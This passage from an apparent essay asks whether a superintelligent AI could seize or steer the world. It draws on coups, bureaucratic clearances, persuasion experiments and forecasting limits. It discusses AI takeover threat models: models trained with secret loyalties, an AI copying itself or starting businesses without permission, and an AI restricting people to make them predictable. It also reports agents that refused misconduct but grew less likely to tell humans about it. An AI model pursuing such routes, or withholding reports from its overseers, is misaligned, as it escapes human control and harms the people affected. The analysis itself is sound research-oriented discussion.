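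The same arithmetic works against a team when one mistake can ruin the whole effort. If each of 10,000 agents working on a secret plot had one chance in a thousand of giving it away, discovery would be almost certain. A government also cannot discard a failed famine policy the way a mathematician discards a failed proof. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore strong evidence that AI teams can be powerful, but weak evidence that someone could control them equally well in politics or war. It also doesn't show how much the organization itself contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with fewer agents given more time.

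### Officers and soldiers who refused

Control loss can protect the people who live under a ruler. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he did not trust the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

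Petrov refused to pass on a warning he did not believe. People often overstate this by saying he disobeyed an order and prevented a nuclear war. No one had ordered him to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. A well-designed AI system could have made the same inference about the number of missiles. A simpler program that forwarded every alarm would have left the country's leaders only a few minutes to work out whether the warning was real.

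Soldiers made a more direct difference in Romania in 1989. The army shot protesters in the city of Timișoara on December 17. Five days later, in Bucharest, it joined the protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled. He still had the legal right to give orders, but the army would no longer carry them out.

In China that year, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and a military court later sent him to prison. The government brought in other units, and on the night of June 3–4 soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. One refusal seldom protects anyone if the ruler can find a replacement. Enough people have to refuse at about the same time to stop the ruler, and each risks punishment if the others obey.

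### Coups with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a check on seizing power. Anyone attempting it has always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. If machines could do these jobs, a small group would no longer need other people's consent. The group could be a government that already commands the machines, or the leaders of a company that builds them.

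Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, in the name of efficiency or security. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions later adopt, and an AI that helps build its successors might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. They want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and prevent anyone from controlling them alone.

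Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects a similar concentration. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest systems, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. He added that nobody yet knows how to choose those minds' values.

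Replacing officers with AI also creates risks for the person planning a coup. He has to trust the system, and he can no longer rely on people to check what it is doing. If it is misaligned, it may take power for itself, so an attempt at a human takeover could make an AI takeover easier. Even a loyal system would make the ruler dependent on whoever can change its software. He would have fewer people to fear than a dictator with a human army, but any one of them could do much more damage.

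Critics can also object that the machines would have to be far better than today's. No country can yet replace its army with robots, and a coup attempted too early would still need people to control the streets and run the power stations. Rivals might use capable AI of their own to detect the plot. These objections are strongest while several groups have similar systems, and weaker when a government that already has legal control of the armed forces replaces its soldiers gradually, because it would have no single suspicious event to hide.

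Human refusal makes repression harder but is not a reliable barrier. China's leaders had to look for soldiers who would fire, but they managed to find them. Dictators also have to pay for loyalty, as Wintrobe pointed out. Machine soldiers would make repression easier and cheaper even where it was already possible.

AI systems can also refuse. Zarov and colleagues tested organizations made up of copies of their model at several points in training, to see how they behaved when something was wrong. No agent took control away from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 percent of the copies playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training continued, the agents became less likely to tell humans what was happening in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, two of the three tested. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that this was because training never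 rewarded reporting. If agents refuse a request without reporting it, a plotter could reword it or give it to another system without anyone outside finding out.

If every soldier were a copy of the same model, they would probably all make the same choice about whether to obey an order. If trained well, they could be a stronger check on a ruler than a human army, because no copy would have to wonder whether the others would join it in refusing. But if a ruler found a way to make one copy obey, it would work on the others too.

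### What DOGE tested

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) acted on one version of these hopes. President Donald Trump created it in January 2025, and the businessman Elon Musk led it in practice for its first few months. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Henry Farrell traces part of its inspiration to speculation about AI. If officials exist to carry out the leader's program but mostly obstruct it, replacing them with obedient machines looks like an obvious improvement. Farrell accepts that DOGE had many other causes. He contrasts it with reformers who also dislike red tape but want to give officials more freedom to do what obviously needs doing.

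In October 2024 Musk suggested cutting at least $2 trillion from an annual federal budget of nearly $7 trillion. He later spoke of $1 trillion, and in April 2025 he forecast savings of $150 billion for the following year. DOGE eventually claimed on its website to have saved about $214 billion in total. That figure was unaudited, and reporters who checked DOGE's list of savings found serious errors, including an $8 million contract entered as $8 billion. Total federal spending rose by about 4 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, although the government employed over 200,000 fewer civilians by the end of 2025.

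The makeup of federal spending stood in the way of Musk's target more than officials did. Officials' pay and benefits account for less than 5 percent of that spending, so dismissing every civilian employee would have saved less than a quarter of the original $2 trillion. Most other spending goes on pensions, health care, defense and interest on the national debt, and the president cannot cut much of that without Congress.

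DOGE was much more successful at stopping things. Within months it had helped to dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid, despite lawsuits and protests from the agency's staff. If DOGE's real aim was to weaken parts of the government that the president disliked, and not to save money, it achieved considerably more than its accounts suggest. Shutting an agency is easier than running one because it requires only a few people to do their jobs well, rather than thousands every day.

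DOGE was a poor test of what a superintelligence could do in the officials' place, because its AI tools were crude. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used a language model to pick contracts for cancellation. ProPublica found that the model had read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and had wrongly valued many of them at $34 million each. A better system would have read the whole contract, but it would still have needed information about which of the department's work mattered, and some of that was in the heads of the people DOGE wanted to remove. In February 2025 the government dismissed staff at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. It had trouble reaching some of the staff because it had already shut off their work email.

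## Needing the agreement of people who can refuse

A president can dismiss many of the officials who work for him, but most large plans also depend on people who don't work for him. Landowners, companies, courts and other governments can refuse or set conditions. A clearance is a single agreement that a plan needs from someone who could refuse. The jobs program in Oakland, California, is the classic example of a plan that stalled for lack of clearances even though hardly anyone opposed it.

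### Three thousand jobs in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, announced $23 million of public works in Oakland and said they would create 3,000 jobs. It wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. Much of the plan depended on an aircraft maintenance hangar, which the Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build with federal money and lease to World Airways. The airline would hire unemployed local people.

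By the end of 1971 the agency had spent about $10 million. The program had created at most about 100 jobs, and few if any went to the people it was meant to help. The architects got their contracts for the hangar only that year.

Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, traced how this happened. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, points out that money was available, local people seemed to favor the plan, and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". World Airways wanted the hangar but rejected any contract that would let the government reclaim money if the hiring fell short. When the Port asked for nearly $5 million more to cover rising costs, the EDA used the request to press the airline about hiring, and construction waited until the agency refused the money. The training plan needed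 approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a California agency. After nearly two years of talks, one of the federal departments vetoed it.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances. If each independently has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is p^70. That is about 50 percent when p is 99 percent, and about 3 percent when p is 95 percent. A planner could therefore be right to expect each person to agree, even though the project will probably not happen.

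### Asking twice

Many federal programs work, though by this arithmetic almost none should. Elinor Bowen's explanation, published in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 1982, is that people who are refused can try again. If each clearance gets two independent tries, each with a 95 percent chance of success, it fails only once in 400 times, and the chance of getting all 70 clearances rises from 3 percent to 84 percent.

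| Chance of a yes on each try | All 70, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | Under 0.0001% | 6% | 57% |

Persistence matters more here than skill. If a plan needs 70 people to agree, a negotiator who persuades each person 99 percent of the time, but asks only once, completes the plan about half the time. One who succeeds 95 percent of the time, but asks again after a refusal, completes it much more often.

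Bowen also suggested reducing the number of separate decisions. A planner who packages the 70 clearances into ten deals, each with a 95 percent chance of approval, gets all ten 60 percent of the time. Early agreements can also make later ones more likely, because people like to join something that is already going ahead. If the first ten clearances have a 95 percent chance each and their success raises the other sixty to 99.9 percent each, the whole plan has a 56 percent chance. The planner can also drop the parts of the plan that need the most signatures, although in Oakland that might have meant dropping the promise to hire the unemployed.

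None of these percentages comes from data. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and argued that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The model is useful for showing how quickly small risks compound and how quickly repeated attempts reduce them, but not for estimating how likely a real program is to fail.

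The most important assumption is that a second try is independent of the first. An official who was too busy the first time may well agree later, but one who thinks the plan is wrong will probably refuse again. If each of the 70 clearances has a 1 percent chance of depending on someone who will never agree, the plan can succeed at most 49 percent of the time, however often the planner asks.

An AI system could be very persistent. It could redraft a rejected application overnight, answer every objection at length and keep trying indefinitely. It could also make the same proposal in many places at once. If a plan has a 3 percent chance in any one city, and the cities decide independently, proposing it in a hundred cities gives about a 95 percent chance that at least one accepts. This helps if the aim is to build a hangar in any city that will agree, but not if the aim is to help the unemployed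 in Oakland.

Speed helps less, because other people set the timetable. If 70 clearances come one after another and each takes three weeks, the process lasts four years even if the applicant replies within a second. Officials who received thousands of applications from tireless applicants would probably introduce fees, limits or filters, so persistence would help less as more applicants had it.

### Trials, houses and water pipes

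Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, uses the rules governing medical research to argue that obstacles like these limit much of what people hope AI will achieve. Testing a new drug in people takes about seven years and costs more than a billion dollars. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful. Doctors recently saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. They have the science to treat other children the same way but cannot easily do so, since manufacturing is so expensive, partly because of regulation. Teslo compares this to housing, which costs more than ever even though builders have long known how to improve it. She sees that as a matter of political will.

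The drug figures are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers may have found the easier drugs first, which would make later ones cost more even without regulation. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so the cost of each success includes many failures. A system that could pick candidates three times as well would cut that cost sharply without changing any rules. But it couldn't shorten the time a patient has to take a drug before its long-term effects appear.

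In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives a broader list of obstacles and doubts that superintelligence would bring the explosive economic growth some people expect. He thinks the planet would soon run short of land, water and energy if large economies grew by 10 percent a year, which would double their output about every seven years. He also thinks nobody can design physical products without repeated trial and error, because no simulation captures how real materials behave.

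Both limits slow a superintelligence more than they stop it. Growth can come from using fewer materials as well as from using more. Engineers already simulate car crashes and computer chips well enough to need far fewer physical tests than they once did, and a system with many laboratories could also learn from many mistakes at once.

Fukuyama's best example of the need for consent is a city water system. An engineer at an AI company had told an audience that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, unionized workers fear losing their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs profit from selling water and will fight to keep doing so. A superintelligent machine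 might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

People can overcome this kind of resistance. In 1993 Ek Sonn Chan took charge of the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, which was losing about 70 percent of its water to leaks and theft. He cut off powerful customers who refused to pay, rewarded staff who did their jobs and dismissed others who took bribes. Within about fifteen years the losses had fallen to around 6 percent, and most of the city had running water day and night. He also had foreign money and government support, which many reformers lack. The case suggests that a capable actor needs authority and backing as well as a good plan. Whether an AI could get that authority and backing depends largely on how well it can win people over.

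### What happens when AI argues with people

At a dinner, an employee of an AI company told Teslo that her work on regulation was pointless because AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". If he is right, AI will soon be able to talk people out of refusing. Several very large experiments on AI persuasion partly support his claim.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

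In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

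The AI won mainly by saying more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. As with Bowen's repeated requests, much of the AI's success came from quantity rather than brilliance. This suggests that an AI would have less of an advantage in a short meeting, where nobody can deliver dozens of facts.

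Most of the effect faded within five to ten months. Among people the researchers contacted again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing an opinion is also easier than getting someone to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect came mostly from people who already sympathized with the cause. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the contest with canvassers, the AI also raised over three times as much money for charity, but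 each person was giving away part of a £1 bonus.

These results count against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion in general. They do not settle the narrower prediction, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will not do much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Someone who signs a petition they partly agree with risks very little, whereas an official who approves an illegal shipment may go to prison.

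In all these studies the researchers paid people to sit through the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had to wait until universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, came up naturally, and then argued against the user's view of it. Support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. In another group, a single open conversation on the subject moved support by 21 points.

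After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up, but 40 percent of the group never encountered it. Lack of contact explains only part of the gap. Even if the whole effect came from the 60 percent who did encounter the argument, the effect on them would be about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation. An argument slipped into a chat about household bills is evidently much less persuasive than 15 minutes of debate.

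This helps to explain why Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, even though every political campaign can use the technology. Successful secret campaigns would also be hard to detect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI probably does not yet persuade people better than professionals do in the real world, and adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

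In some ways, getting a clearance could be easier for an AI than swaying an electorate. An official who has to decide on an application has to read it, so the applicant starts with the attention that the hidden chatbot lacked. It also matters less if the persuasion fades, because a signed permit usually stays valid after the signer has forgotten why the case seemed so strong. But officials usually hear from opponents, who may have an AI of their own. Experiments with strangers are weak evidence of how well an AI could persuade someone by deceiving them or by spending a year becoming a trusted friend.

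### Paying, competing and going ahead anyway

A planner who can't persuade people can sometimes pay them. In early 1948, British doctors voted by almost nine to one against joining the new National Health Service. Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, had already won over many senior hospital doctors by letting them keep their private patients while drawing a public salary, and he reportedly said he had "stuffed their mouths with gold". The service opened that July. Some opponents in Fukuyama's water example might accept a similar deal, such as guaranteed pensions for the workers.

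Buying agreement becomes harder as more people hold a veto. Suppose a project is worth $100 million and 70 people can each block it. If each demands $2 million, the total is $140 million and the project fails, although smaller payments would have left everyone better off. An AI would also need its own or someone else's money, and anyone it tried to bribe could report it.

Competition can also make it harder to refuse. Teslo writes that Chinese biotechnology companies had no part in large Western drug companies' licensing deals a decade ago and now account for more than half of them. She treats this as evidence of what faster clinical trials can do, and it puts pressure on American regulators to speed up too. Similarly, a company that refuses to let AI make its decisions may lose customers to one that agrees, even if the managers of both would rather have waited.

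This pressure works only on people who lose by refusing. Homeowners who block new building often gain from it, because scarcity raises the price of their houses. For decades, residents have left cities with expensive housing for cheaper places, and many of those cities still build very little.

Finally, an actor can go ahead without asking. Uber began carrying passengers in many cities without the licenses that taxi drivers needed. By the time officials responded, it had thousands of customers who would complain if it disappeared. This doesn't always work, and Uber withdrew from Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taxi meters. The approach works best when the actor can start without the objector's help. Nobody can secretly replace a city's water pipes, but an AI that can pay for computing power may be able to start a business, or copy itself, without anyone having decided whether it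 should.

### All seventy, or any one

Building something lasting usually requires many people to agree and to keep agreeing, whereas one person's mistake may be enough to break something. Suppose that 70 people are each 99 percent reliable. A planner who needs all of them to do their part succeeds about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). An intruder who needs any one of them to open the wrong email or accept a bribe therefore also succeeds about half the time. Each additional person lowers the planner's chance of success and raises the intruder's.

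Two American pipeline cases from 2021 show that disrupting infrastructure can require less agreement from others than building it. The company behind Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada, applied for a permit in 2008 and abandoned the project in June 2021, after more than a decade of lawsuits, protests and reversals by successive presidents. A month earlier, criminals had broken into Colonial Pipeline's computers with a single stolen password. The company shut down its pipeline for several days to contain the damage, cutting off the source of nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The attackers needed no permits, and much of the disruption came from the company's own precautions.

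Repeated attempts widen the difference, because disruption, like the takeover attempts MIRI describes, needs to succeed only once. The builder can also try again, but each attempt may take years, and the builder has to maintain every earlier agreement in the meantime.

Seizing control falls between building and breaking in how much cooperation it needs. A small group may take over a headquarters or a computer network quickly, as DOGE did with the foreign aid agency. Running what it has seized takes far more cooperation, unless machines can do the work. So a takeover that depends on human labor still needs something like Oakland's 70 clearances, but only after it has begun, when it may already have done a good deal of harm.

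Human obstruction therefore protects against some plans better than others. It works well against the plots that Elkus criticizes, in which an AI has to keep dozens of people and several governments working toward the same end. It also slows the spread of AI through the economy, which gives people more time to notice problems. But an AI that can choose among plans has reason to pick one that needs few approvals, and if its plan needs no one's cooperation, it has less reason to spare people. An AI that repeatedly failed to get water systems built might still be able to shut one down.

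Obstruction also hinders people trying to prevent harm. A law on AI safety needs votes, a treaty needs agreement between governments that distrust one another, and an order to switch off a data center may have to survive a court challenge. An attacker can act before the defenders get the approval they need.

People can reduce this imbalance by requiring more people to approve dangerous acts. The United States requires at least two authorized people to act together in handling or launching nuclear weapons. If each had a 1 percent chance of going along with a misuse, and they decided independently, the chance that both would do so would be one in 10,000. The rule causes little disruption because launching missiles isn't part of daily work, whereas a similar check on every email or software update would halt ordinary work. The protection depends on the second person making a real decision and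 on there being no other way to do the same damage.

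## How far ahead anyone can predict

An actor that needs nobody's permission still has to predict the results of its actions. Watts thought friction in war would survive every advance in technology, partly because differences too small to detect can grow until they decide a battle. If such differences also decide most outcomes in politics and business, a superintelligence could change the world a great deal without being able to choose what those changes would be.

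### Why better measurements buy so little time

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation of the weather partway through, typing in 0.506 where the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two looked unrelated. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and systems that have it are called chaotic. Such systems can obey exact rules with no element of chance, but long forecasts of them still fail because nobody can measure the starting point exactly.

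Suppose the first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ, and the error grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after a time t it has reached δe^(λt). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If errors grow tenfold a day, λ is about 2.3 per day. Measurements a thousand times better make δ a thousand times smaller, which adds ln(1,000)/2.3, or three days. Gaining six days would take measurements a million times better.

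The atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula suggests. Small disturbances such as gusts grow faster than large ones such as storms, so λ rises as the remaining errors shrink. If the first thousandfold reduction in error extended the forecast by three days, the next by a day and a half, and so on by halves, no amount of further reduction would extend it by more than six days in total. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather has a fixed limit of this kind, and meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks.

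### Pinball and brains

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power could not predict the distant future of a chaotic system. It is responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could be certain of the future because it knew the position of every object and every force acting on it. Its argument is that quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, and approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present does not give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. In pinball, for example, if each bounce magnifies errors fivefold, an error the width of an atom grows to the width of the ball in about 12 bounces.

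Heninger and Johnson think human brains may set a similar limit. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If the whole brain amplifies tiny disturbances, some of what a person does will be unpredictable, and a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people. They think chaos probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

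Even if they are right, unpredictability gives people only limited protection from manipulation. A swindler needs to know that his victim will probably send the money, not what the victim will be thinking next Tuesday. One commenter on their essay makes roughly this point, noting that people are easy to manipulate and that other people already do it all the time. Another finds it mildly reassuring that a manipulator might have to keep intervening, because a retreat in the countryside could then be enough to clear the victim's mind. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months, which is consistent with a need for repeated intervention, but ordinary forgetting explains it just as well.

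### Experts, superforecasters and 160 teams

Social prediction has a poor record even where nobody has shown that chaos is to blame. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts and waited to see which came true. Tetlock reported in his 2005 book that the experts had barely beaten random guessing. Their predictions were also less accurate the further ahead they looked, and were close to chance for events five years away.

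Tetlock later identified a small group he called superforecasters, who did much better on questions that mostly had answers within a year. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. Skill can therefore considerably extend how far ahead people can predict, at least over months.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether more data and better software would improve predictions. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of some 4,200 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material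 hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well.

This result gives serious reason to doubt that data and computing power can reveal how a particular life will go, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the surveys missed most of what happened to the children between interviews. A system with daily records of millions of families would have far more information. Many plans also don't require predicting particular lives. An insurer can predict how many of its customers will crash their cars next year without knowing which ones.

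### AI against the best human forecasters

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench. It scores the probabilities that forecasters give for future events. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. In October 2026 Harford reported that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialized AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. The institute had already published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July.

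Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which the superforecasters, who normally work in teams, worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Some AI systems may also have copied the betting odds that came with the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat those odds. Testing so many at once requires a strict standard of proof, which could hide a small real advantage.

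The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by holding new contests. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters answer the same questions, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average points per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

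| Contest | AI team's score | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The AI team had almost closed the gap by 2026, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI in the summer contest. De Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026) thinks the machines' main advantage is how much they can read. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete. He now says they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as working through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

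These results are consistent so far with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. AI and human scores could be converging because both are near the limit of what anyone can know, or because AI is about to surpass humans. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander expects two more years of results to settle the question.

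A planner also needs to predict what would happen if something changed, which is a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. Knowing who will probably win an election is less useful than knowing what would happen if a particular scandal came out first. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there believed in November 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are now testing AI on a computer strategy game because, unlike with a real country, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

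Unprecedented events are also hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes, one of those problems, in September.

### Engineers, chief executives and unwinnable games

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use limits like these to argue that AI won't take over. They say that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to look, and that past a certain horizon, as with the weather, even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. Nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until most of the ten years have passed, whereas engineers can test a bridge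 design before building it.

They imagine two companies, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have much advantage. Similarly, an AI with its own long-term aims would be competing against people aided by powerful AI tools that do short tasks and have no long-term aims.

One reader objected that the division between jobs is wrong. Scientists may follow a program for decades, as when Grigori Perelman completed Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works. The all-AI company might also win without seeing further ahead than its rival. It would gain from speed alone if it noticed a failing product within an hour and its rival noticed at the next monthly meeting.

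In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that many problems have no clever shortcut for a superintelligence to find. Even a brilliant chess player with only a king and pawns will lose to a mediocre player who has all the pieces. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably let top human players consistently beat a superintelligence at the strategy game StarCraft. He compares an AI setting out to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts with one worker on a map already full of enemy bases. He asks how such an AI could win "if it can't even predict the weather for next week".

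Hoel is right that some positions are lost, although chess engines have won from worse positions than people expected. He also cites a widely believed conjecture in computer science that, for some problems, no method can find the best answer quickly in every case. But the best answer is often unnecessary. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is one of these problems, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

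His game also assumes that the AI starts alone with almost nothing. One of his readers thought it more likely that people would willingly hand their decisions to AI, until they depended on it as they now depend on electricity. Another replied to the question about the weather that an AI could choose a plan that works in any weather, much as Genghis Khan conquered without being able to forecast the next week's weather.

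### Steering without a forecast

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay accept that a superintelligence would not know everything but deny that this would keep it near the human level. One commenter imagines an AI that matches ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed. In the commenter's view, this AI still couldn't predict the weather a year ahead, but nobody could compete with it. Scott Alexander, replying to a reader on Astral Codex Ten, also accepts that prediction has some limit but says it could be close to the level of the best current forecasters or far beyond it.

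Another commenter argues that intelligence is more about steering events than predicting them. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but he keeps it within reach of his flippers. Engineers call this feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring and correcting.

In the earlier system, errors grow tenfold a day. If an actor corrects the system to within a millimeter once a week, the error grows to ten kilometers before the next correction. Daily corrections keep it within a centimeter, and hourly corrections keep it within about 1.1 millimeters. The actor only needs to forecast as far as its next correction, so reacting faster can replace predicting further ahead. A superintelligence might have a much larger advantage over people in speed than in foresight.

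Chaos can even help someone steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In 1985, NASA used the chaotic pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun to send an old satellite past a comet with very little fuel. But the satellite's controllers knew the forces precisely, and nothing was trying to stop them. One commenter notes that opponents who react faster can cancel each push with much less intelligence than it took to plan. Opponents can also act at random. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses by rolling a die loses only a third of the rounds on average, however clever the other player is.

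Feedback also fails when results arrive late. Most people have turned a shower too hot because the water took several seconds to warm up. Governments have the same difficulty with schools, whose effects may take twenty years to appear. Thinking faster would not shorten that wait, because the children still have to grow up. Feedback also can't correct an action that can't be undone, such as releasing a virus.

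An actor can reduce the need for forecasts by choosing goals that tolerate error. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than reaching one exact state. For example, the human body stays near 37°C without any forecast of the weather. Spare money, fuel and equipment let an actor survive a wider range of events, as General Groves's budget did for the Manhattan Project.

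A powerful actor can also make the world more predictable. As Harford reports, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A prison governor knows where every inmate will sleep tonight without understanding any of them. Such control takes a good deal of power to begin with, and simplifying the world can destroy something important, as the German foresters did when they cleared away the undergrowth. But an AI that predicts people badly might have a reason to restrict them, because that would make them easier to predict.

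### Small advantages, many times over

A forecaster who is only slightly better than others can gain a great deal by betting often. Someone who wins 52 percent of even bets has only a 52 percent chance of being ahead after one bet. After 1,000 independent bets of the same size, he has about an 89 percent chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 he is almost certain to be.

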